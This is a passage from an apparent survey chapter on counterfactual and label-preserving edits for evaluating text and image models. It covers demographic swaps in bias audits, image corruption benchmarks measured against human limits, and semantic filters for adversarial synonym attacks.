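Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short sentences. A program filled eleven templates with different people and emotions, producing pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They ran the sentences through 219 systems from a competition to rate the emotion in tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that two sentences should get the same score if they differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned. The sentences have no human ratings to confirm this, but the assumption is reasonable for sentences this simple.

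Most of the systems consistently scored one gender or race slightly higher. For anger, 21 of 46 systems gave higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men. The other 12 showed no significant difference between genders, but the two scores within a pair differed by about 0.04 on average, compared with less than 0.02 in the 34 systems that consistently scored one gender higher. A test that measured only the size of the changes would therefore have picked out the 12 systems with no consistent difference instead of the 34 that had one.

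Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. One gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *ε*

for every comment *x* and every variant *x*′ that swaps one identity term for another, where *ε* is a small permitted difference.

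Garg and colleagues also noted that some pairs should not get the same score. For example, changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes the insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

To avoid most of these asymmetric pairs, they focused on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. If a comment is toxic only because it mentions a particular group, most swaps will make it harmless, so these pairs should mostly start from toxic comments. One exception they give is "black power", which becomes more likely to be toxic when changed to "white power".

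Garg and colleagues then trained classifiers to give similar scores to both versions of a comment. In the strictest version, the average gap between scores on non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. But this classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that swapping the term should change the answer. Another version applied this training only to non-toxic comments, but its gap on toxic comments still fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. Like the image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested, these classifiers learned to keep their scores stable even in cases where the answer should have changed.

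### What a name signals

Terms like "gay" and "straight" name the attribute being changed, but a personal name only hints at it and also hints at other attributes. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that South Indian names often indicate caste and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Names can also indicate religion, and their associations with gender change over time and differ between countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

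Names are also an unreliable guide to how people describe themselves. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the output of tools that infer gender or race from names with the self-reports of nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles, most of them in the United States. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The tools misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

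These errors matter less if the evaluator only wants to know how a model reacts to a name that readers associate with a group. Even then, if a model responds differently to Lakisha than to Amanda, the cause could be race, apparent class or one name being rarer in the training data. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged scores over ten names for each combination of race and gender, which reduces the influence of any one name. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a property that most names on a list share, such as being rare.

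*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess emergency patients, separates some of these effects. Its main swap changes both the patient's gender and first name. A second swap changes only the gender, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from the same gender and race pool. If the third swap changes the model's assessment as often as the main one, the main result is weak evidence of gender bias. The gender-only swap has a drawback, since a man called Keisha is unusual and a model may react to that.

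*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests each model on the same case under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. In one condition the case states the patient's race and sex, and in the other only the name suggests them. A model whose answers change with the name but not with the explicit statement may be responding to something about the name other than the race and sex it suggests.

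### Mistakes in the rewriting

A program that swaps words from a list will soon make grammatical errors. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and Qian and colleagues give a sentence that needs both: "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". Changing "he" to "they" also requires changing the verb, or "he already is" becomes "they already is". Some group terms have other meanings, so a program that changes "white" to "Asian" may produce "an Asian shirt". Some names are also ordinary words. The Equity Evaluation Corpus includes Frank, Josh, Heather and Ebony, and a system that ignores capital letters could read "Frank" as a positive adjective.

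A grammatical swap can still damage an item. "Maria told John that she had won" makes clear who won, but "Ahmed told John that he had won" doesn't. A program that changes every gendered word turns "she saw her husband" into "he saw his wife", which alters two people when the evaluator may have meant to alter one. If the answer to a question is a person's name, the program has to change the answer key as well.

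Qian and colleagues tried to solve these problems by training a language model on human rewrites. Their dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. One crowdworker marked the words that indicated a person's gender, race or age, a second recorded which group each word referred to, and a third rewrote the passage for a different group, changing as little else as possible. The trained model takes a passage, a word in it and a target group, and writes the new version.

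They compared it with two rule-based programs on the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her":

| Rewriter | Output | Overlap with human rewrites on the whole test set (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PANDA | "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her." | 86.7 |
| AugLy | "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek before sliding in next to him." | 80.6 |
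| TextFlint | No change | 72.3 |

The trained rewriter did best, but overlap is a weak measure here because most words should stay the same. A long passage with one forgotten pronoun would still score highly. The rewriter also makes simple mistakes, such as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", where the crowdworker had written "An".

Four experts audited 300 of the crowdworkers' rewrites, two per rewrite. At least one expert found an incomplete or incorrect change in 25.7% of the rewrites, and typos or unnatural wording in 18.0%. In one passage about a naturalist, the crowdworker changed "his second year" to "her second year" but left the next "he" unchanged. The experts also found a changed fact in 44.7% of rewrites, such as Queen Victoria becoming King Victor. Such a change would invalidate a test of historical knowledge, but not necessarily a reading test in which the passage and question both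 mention King Victor.

The audit covered the human rewrites but not the trained rewriter's output, so it gives no validity rate for the tests that Qian and colleagues ran with the rewriter. In those tests, RoBERTa changed 4.66% of its predictions on average after a swap. If the rewriter makes mistakes nearly as often as the crowdworkers did, faulty rewrites could account for much of that figure. The rate was 6.93% on CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are acceptable English, so a grammatical error in a rewrite can change the correct answer.

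### Whether race can change on its own

One philosophical objection is that even a flawless rewrite can't change only a person's demographic group. Suppose a job application says that Malik led the Black students' association at his university. Changing only the name to Connor gives the applicant an unusual history for someone with that name, but if the evaluator changes the association too, the applications differ in more than the name.

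Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against detecting discrimination by asking what would happen if only a person's race changed. The idea is well established in American law. An essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a court asking whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann's objection goes further than the usual one, that nobody can change a person's race. She argues that social practices make racial categories what they are, so an account of discrimination has to start from those practices. She also holds that "discrimination", like "cruel", both describes an act and condemns it, so a measured difference in treatment can't establish discrimination without a moral argument about what is fair.

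Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not people's identities, so their intervention is well defined. Another common reply is to study perceived race instead of race itself, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant view in research on causal inference. This suits language models, whose information about a person usually comes only from a text. A third reply, discussed in a follow-up essay in Phenomenal World, is to trace the separate paths by which race affects an outcome and allow only effects through fair paths, which requires someone to decide which paths are fair.

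These replies work if the evaluator claims only that certain words changed the output. They don't show that the change was wrong, or that a model with stable outputs is fair. Asymmetric counterfactuals support Kohler-Hausmann on this point, because nobody can decide which pairs should get equal scores without knowing how people use the words against each other.

### Asking doctors about swapped cases

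In medicine, an evaluator can ask people with the relevant training whether a swap should change the answer. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, did this for 84 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis, including the question about opioids for a dying patient. In 91% of cases, three palliative-care physicians judged that the ideal answers should not differ. But agreement between the physicians was poor, and it was lower on whether the ideal answers should differ than on how similar the model's two answers were. Some of the pairs are debatable. For example, a patient with kidney failure may need a different opioid from a patient with cancer, because the kidneys clear the breakdown products of morphine.

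In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians make treatment decisions for each version of a case instead of comparing the versions. The physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen, and whether they needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority decision on the original was the answer key. If a gender swap changed what a patient needed, the physicians' accuracy on the swapped cases should have fallen too.

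The physicians' figure fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three decisions when GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender. For four of the five models tested, the average fall was 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Llama and GPT-4o are close to the physicians, so the evidence of excess sensitivity to gender comes mainly from Qwen and DeepSeek. All of these models are much less capable than current models.

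Before making the swaps, the researchers removed cases containing any term from a list of sex-related words, such as "pregnant" and "prostate". This left 59 of the 100 cancer cases for the gender edits. The list also includes "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", which often appear in cases where sex is irrelevant, but it omits "haemoglobin" and "haemophilia". To allow for remaining mistakes, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over the gender edits and two changes of tone, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the DeepSeek model lost 14.2. Changes in the patients' medical needs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

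The models may still have been reacting to the edit itself rather than to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe a swap as a compound treatment because it changes the wording along with the attribute. They found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant. A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that alters about as much text as the swap does. In one of their tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from altering 5% of the text to 60%.

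With paraphrases matched in this way, Yang and colleagues re-examined a dataset by Gourabathina's group and found no significant effect of gender in either of two Llama models. This doesn't rule out a small effect, because the dataset has only 100 cases. At that size, a 10% rate of changed answers has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

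Counting changed answers can miss a bias that shows up in the direction of the changes. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether 4,472 biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the model's preference for "professor", usually by too little to change the answer. A medical study could check whether swaps towards one sex lead to less treatment on average. It could also use physicians' decisions on the swapped cases to identify those in which less treatment is correct.

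## Corrupting and transforming images

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone darkens it, blurs it slightly or saves it as a smaller file. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no single one determines what it shows. Evaluators of image classifiers have therefore often reused the original labels without checking the edited images.

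The labels can still become wrong. Heavy blur can hide the dog, and a crop can cut it out. Mirroring the picture reverses the answer to "Is the dog to the left of the ball?", and a colour shift may change the answer to "What colour is the ball?" How much blur is safe depends on how specific the labels are, because someone who can still see a dog may be unable to tell a whippet from an Italian greyhound.

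### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs whose standard task is to sort them into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to its 50,000 validation images, each at five levels of severity:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
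| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the metric divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) is the error rate of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

*CE*(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*).

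The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, but it also made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images. A second version of the metric subtracts the clean error rate from each term. On that version ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich did not have people classify the corrupted images. They argued that people cope well with new corruptions, such as Instagram filters, but they also described the severity of their own corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the images, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object.

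Unrecognisable images push a network's corruption error towards 100%, because they add the same errors to its sum and to AlexNet's. Suppose that as fog goes from severity 1 to 5, AlexNet's error rate rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, and a newer network's rises from 30% to 70% in the same steps. The newer network's corruption error is then 71%. If 40% of the images at severity 5 are unrecognisable and both networks fail on all of them, leaving out those images lowers the corruption error to 67%.

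### People and networks on the same images

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran twelve laboratory experiments, most with five or six people. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "chair". Across 82,880 trials, people and three networks did about equally well on greyscale images and images with altered colours. People did better on all the other degradations, by a wide margin on uniform noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every image as "bottle".

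The researchers then trained networks on degraded images. Each network outperformed people on the degradation it was trained on, but a network trained on one kind of noise performed close to chance on another kind that looks much the same to people. An image can therefore contain enough information to identify its label even when people can no longer recognize the object.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use this point to defend a much harder benchmark. They argue that the web images used to train models already include blur and JPEG damage, so they invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They set the highest level so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. To show that the images could still be classified, they trained a network on the distortions, and its accuracy on mosaics rose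 from 45.2% to 80.6%. But they acknowledge that the network probably uses cues that people would not. For example, it might identify a boat from the surrounding water, so its accuracy would not show that the boat is still visible.

They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) had already found that the best models matched or beat people on a different set of distortions. The 2018 results are therefore no longer good evidence that people outperform the best models.

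A severity scale based on networks is a poor substitute for testing people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks showed the opposite pattern. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) estimated the level of degradation at which people are right half the time. That level is useful for comparing people with networks, but it is too high a limit for test items because people get half the images wrong.

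### Setting the limit by human performance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set a stricter limit, the point at which people start to do worse than on the original images. They found it as follows:

1. They applied eight transformations at random strengths, making 1,000 pairs of original and transformed images for each.
2. They showed the images for 200 milliseconds to about 2,000 people recruited online, who said whether each contained a car. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
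3. They scored the visible change in each pair as 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The score runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for a total loss.
4. They grouped the pairs by score and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy dropped significantly.

These are the resulting accuracy limits. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and only four transformations were tested on them.

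| Transformation | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | Not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | Not tested |

A classifier meets the requirement if it is at least as accurate on images changed within the limit as on the originals. None of the 13 classifiers met it with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet-50's accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% with noise.

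ImageNet-C's brightness changes exceed the human limit, but its noise, defocus blur and frost stay within it. The worry about severity 5 therefore seems justified for some corruptions but not others, at least when the task is to spot a car. Choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder, and someone who can make out a car through heavy blur may not be able to tell a convertible from a sports car. The limit also depends on the size of the study, because with fewer answers, drops in human performance are harder to detect and the limit comes out higher.

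In a follow-up with 7,718 people and 16 categories, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*) found that human accuracy falls slowly at first, then sharply past a turning point. They also found that ImageNet-C covers only 33% to 59% of the range of visible change, depending on the corruption. It has almost no images with mild Gaussian noise, so it favours models that cope with heavy noise. Human accuracy fell similarly under four kinds of noise, so an evaluator could measure it for one kind and reuse the limit for the others. The method does not extend to rotation or other geometric edits, because the score applies only to changes in pixel values.

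### Flips, rotations and crops

Rotating an image by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9 but leaves an 8 unchanged. Mirroring turns "b" into "d" and makes a shop sign hard to read. It also swaps left and right, which matters whenever a question or caption mentions a side.

*MIRAGE* (2025) flips images to test the spatial abilities of vision-language models. One question asks how many brooms are to the right of some hanging plants. After a horizontal flip, the brooms that were on the right are on the left, so the original answer may be wrong. *SVQA-R1* (2025) changes the answer together with the image, including the coordinates of any box drawn around an object.

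A simpler solution is to leave such items alone. *SIGMA* (2026), which trains a model to locate edits in images, found that 5.7% of its editing instructions mention a side. Because training flips half the images, about 2.9% of the examples could have instructions that point to the wrong place. Its corrected procedure skips the flip for those instructions. *Augment the Pairs* (2023) does the same for captions containing "left" or "right", and skips colour changes when a caption names a colour. A word list will miss "clockwise" and "the driver's side", and it will needlessly exclude "The man left the room". Missing a phrase is the worse mistake because it leaves a wrong label in the data, whereas a needless exclusion only loses some variety.

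Crops cause a different problem because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) shows a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. A random crop may show only the barn, or no object at all, but it keeps the label "ox". *Label Refinery* (2018) notes that a popular training method uses crops as small as 8% of the image, and that the label is often very inaccurate for these crops.

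### Classes that lose accuracy

Data augmentation, which means training on edited copies, helps some classes and harms others, possibly because cropping can make an image's label wrong. According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero and colleagues found in 2022 that the effects of cropping and colour changes on ImageNet depend on the class. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeated the cropping experiment on three smaller datasets. As the crops became more aggressive, average accuracy first rose, then fell as some classes lost accuracy sharply.

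*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared networks trained with and without random crops and found that the crops lowered accuracy on 12.3% of ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell by 22.0 points on cassette players and 21.2 on maillots, a kind of swimsuit. A small crop of a cassette player may show only a speaker, so the network would learn to label speakers as cassette players. But the researchers saw no pattern in the affected classes, which is some evidence against a single explanation like this.

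Overlapping classes are another possible cause. ImageNet also has a class for tape players and a second class for maillots, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that are arguably correct. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) uses annotations that allow several labels per photograph to account for this ambiguity. Researchers could test the cropping explanation directly by giving each crop its own label, as *Re-labeling ImageNet* does, and checking whether the losses disappear.

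### When a small detail decides the label

Specks of calcium less than half a millimetre wide can be an early sign of breast cancer on a mammogram. A blur harmless in a photograph of a car can erase them, so the scan looks healthy but is still labelled "suspicious". Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the right side of the body, which is a real but rare condition. A human limit for scans would have to come from radiologists, because other people can't see the relevant details even in the original.

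Closely related species raise the same difficulty. Black spots on the outer tail feathers help distinguish a downy woodpecker from a hairy woodpecker, but a viewer can still recognise a bird in a photograph far too blurred to identify the species. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) degrades photographs of species and other subjects with increasing blur, noise and compression until the tested model no longer recognises them. It labels the resulting errors as failures of visual evidence. This shows what a particular model can see, but an expert might still identify the bird in the same image.

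### Multimodal models on corrupted images

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of edit to the images in two multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 11 open vision-language models. On MMBench, which relies heavily on perception, a mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. They conclude that how damaged an image looks only weakly predicts how hard it is for a model. However, they did not measure human accuracy, and even a mild glass blur could make small print illegible.

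They kept the questions and answer keys the same for every edit, including flips and colour inversion. Inversion lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.1 points, and turning images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other edits at high severity. They attribute the second result to strong expectations about orientation. But a model that correctly names the new colour of an inverted car, or says that the lamp is now below the table, gets no credit under the old key, so the reported drops include such answers as well as real errors.

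Some models can also answer items correctly without the image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with the images and 42.0% without them. A model can therefore get an item right even after the image has lost all its relevant content, so a high score does not show that the corrupted items are valid. Saxena and colleagues' metric divides a model's drop in accuracy by the difference between its scores with and without the images. A value of 100% means that the corruption removed all the benefit of having the image.

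*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) corrupts videos in twelve ways and tests 23 open models. Obstructions on the glass in front of the camera caused the largest drop in performance for every model, which the paper interprets as a sign that this corruption is consistently challenging. But performance would also drop for every model if the obstructions hid what is needed to answer, and only checking the videos can show which explanation is right.

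Selecting items by how models respond can raise the share of invalid items, much as adversarial search does for text. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from 4,000 candidate items and favours those on which models' answers vary with the severity of the corruption. Answers are especially likely to vary when the corruption hides the relevant object, which can make the item invalid.

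### Edits by generative models

A generative model can redraw a photograph from a written instruction, such as "make the red apple green". It may fail to follow the instruction or change something the instruction didn't mention. *ViPER* (2025) describes open editing models as prone to uncontrollable errors in fine details. It uses an automatic similarity score to discard images that differ too much from the original, then has a language model judge the rest.

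*SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a more specific check that tests individual facts about each edited image. A language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions per edit, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the edit passes only if every answer is correct. The method can miss any change that the questions don't cover.

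*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) had GPT-4o check 78,872 images generated to show particular answers. About 22% did not show the intended answer, and 15% had the answer written on them, which would let a model simply read it. GPT-4o's prompt named the answer, as in "Does this image show a dog?", which may encourage it to say yes. *DreamRealm* (2026) avoids this in its strict mode, where a model answers the original question from the edited image without seeing the intended answer. People then approve or reject each image. For a label-preserving edit, the model's answer should match the original key.

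Acceptance rates can depend heavily on who checks the edits. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) edits images so that a different option becomes the only correct one, and reports that 86.6% of 5,079 edits succeeded. The prompt requires an unambiguous result, but this does not verify that the edited image is unambiguous. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), human reviewers kept only 23.5% of edited images of robot tasks. The tasks and editing models also differ, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to human review.

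*VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) creates training images without free-form editing. For artificial scenes, a program edits a list of the objects and their positions, redraws the scene and calculates the new answer. For most charts, it edits the underlying table and looks up the answer. Photographs have no such list or table, so the program protects the region that contains the answer and edits only the rest. This preserves the answer to "What is written on the sign?" but may not preserve the answer to "How many dogs are there?", because an edit could add a dog to the background.

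### Pixel limits and human limits

Research on adversarial examples usually limits the change to each pixel. An edited image *x*′ is allowed if

maxᵢ |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*,

where *i* runs over all the pixel values. For CIFAR-10, *ε* is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can check this exactly, and researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier keeps its answer for every image within the limit. But the limit says nothing about whether the label is still correct, and invariance-based adversarial examples exploit that gap.

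Perturbations within the standard limit can still make images invalid. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) attacked a strong CIFAR-10 classifier within this limit, and people could not correctly classify about 10% of the resulting images. Of 2,629 images sorted by human answers, 727 counted as invalid. Some of these clearly showed a different class, so both people and the classifier confidently gave an answer that was wrong according to the answer key. A classifier that sees images as people do therefore could not score 100% on such a benchmark.

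Hu and colleagues use a limit tied to what people can see, which allows much larger changes, such as heavy frost. Up to that limit, people did not do detectably worse on average at this task, with these photographs and this kind of corruption. A particular small car may still vanish well below the limit, because the score measures damage across the whole image, including the sky. An adversarial search could find such images, so an evaluator who searches within a human limit still has to show people what the search finds.

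## Automatic checks that meaning is preserved

Evaluators who edit text use semantic filters, which are automatic checks that reject an edited text if its meaning seems too different from the original's. No formula can check this exactly, the way a program can check whether an edited image stays within a pixel limit. Each filter instead measures something that usually goes along with meaning, such as shared words. A filter based on shared words can wrongly accept an edit that reverses the meaning by changing one word, or reject a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but uses different words.

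Take these three sentences:

- Original: "The museum is open to visitors on Mondays."
- Paraphrase: "Visitors can enter the museum on Mondays."
- Reversal: "The museum is closed to visitors on Mondays."

A good filter would accept the paraphrase and reject the reversal.

### Edit distance and word overlap

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is 4 for the reversal and far higher for the paraphrase. A common measure of word overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either. The reversal scores 7/9, or 0.78, and the paraphrase 5/10, or 0.50. Both measures therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original, even though only the paraphrase keeps its meaning.

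A cap on edit distance makes more sense for typos, where it keeps the text readable, but even there it is a poor check on meaning. Morris and colleagues give two edits of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" One changes "summer's" to "winter's", and the other begins "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee". A cap would reject the second edit before the first, although only the first changes the season.

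### Cosine similarity

An embedding, or vector, can represent a whole sentence as well as a word. The cosine similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is

cos(**u**, **v**) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² × √Σ *v*ᵢ²).

Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. For (2, 1) and (1, 1), it is 3/√10, or about 0.95. A filter accepts an edit if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the filter stricter, but it improves the accepted edits only if valid edits tend to score higher than invalid ones.

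Chiang and Lee tested whether this is true of single words. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes. On their scale, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance:

| Substitutes to be separated from true synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
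| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

With its adjusted embedding, TextFooler would therefore probably reject "closed" as a substitute for "open", but it could easily accept "urge" for "recommend". The last score is below chance because other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms. A stricter threshold is then more likely to let through "recommended" than "commend" as a substitute for "recommend", which helps explain why TextFooler produced so many wrong word forms once its thresholds were raised.

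A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, and attacks on classifiers often use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each story, using one type of substitute at a time, and compared the text around each replacement with the original. Antonyms lowered the similarity almost as much as synonyms did. Random common words left the similarity above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid substitutes from invalid ones. Other encoders behaved similarly, and comparing whole stories instead of short stretches raised the scores further. Chiang and Lee note that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

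People's ratings also show that a high sentence threshold is not enough. Hauser and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 7 whether single substitutions by four attacks preserved the meaning of the surrounding text:

| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
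| BAE | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the highest threshold and the worst ratings. Like BERT-Attack, it takes substitutes from BERT without checking whether they resemble the original word, whereas TextFooler requires a word similarity of at least 0.5.

Yet when Hauser and colleagues pooled all 400 substitutions, those with higher word or sentence similarity were much more likely to be judged valid. This result is compatible with the encoder test, because a similarity score can easily detect the many unrelated words in the pool and still fail to distinguish "open" from "closed".

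### Perplexity and grammar checkers

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, detects clumsy substitutions such as "the us and porcelain" for "the us and china". It can't detect a reversal of meaning such as "closed to visitors" for "open to visitors", because both phrases are equally ordinary. Grammar checkers can't detect such reversals either, and they also miss many grammatical errors.

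LanguageTool, the checker that Morris and colleagues used, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed some verbs to forms that were certain to be wrong. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. These missed errors also help explain why the stricter version of TextFooler produced wrong word forms.

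### Thresholds set by human ratings

Morris and colleagues used human judgements to choose their thresholds. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an edit preserved a passage's meaning, and they required an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of another program, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for substitutes, averaged 2.70.

After further human studies, they raised the minimum similarity for words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.90 and set the minimum for sentences at 0.98. They kept TextFooler's search method but applied these thresholds and LanguageTool at every step. The table compares attacks on BERT by the original program and the stricter one. They collected no ratings for SNLI and MNLI, which are entailment benchmarks.

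| | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| Meaning rating, stricter | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |
| Attack success, original (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Attack success, stricter (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

The edits also became harder to spot. People trying to pick out the altered short reviews were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. The share of texts with new grammatical errors fell to zero, but this result is uninformative because LanguageTool did both the filtering and the counting.

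Most of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the word threshold. Removing it while keeping the other two checks raised success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. These figures measure how much each check restricts the attack, not how accurately it identifies bad edits.

Differences in how strictly attacks are filtered can also distort comparisons between them. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm's, but that advantage came from laxer checks. With identical checks, the genetic algorithm did slightly better on short film reviews, at 12.0% against TextFooler's 10.6%.

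Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to synonym substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues also think BERT is more robust than the attacks suggest, but they object to how these thresholds were chosen. A threshold set at the similarity where people rate the average edit "Agree" also excludes every less similar edit that people would have accepted. Suppose people accept 30% of the substitutions with a word similarity between 0.7 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.90 excludes every substitution in that range, including any valid ones that make the classifier fail.

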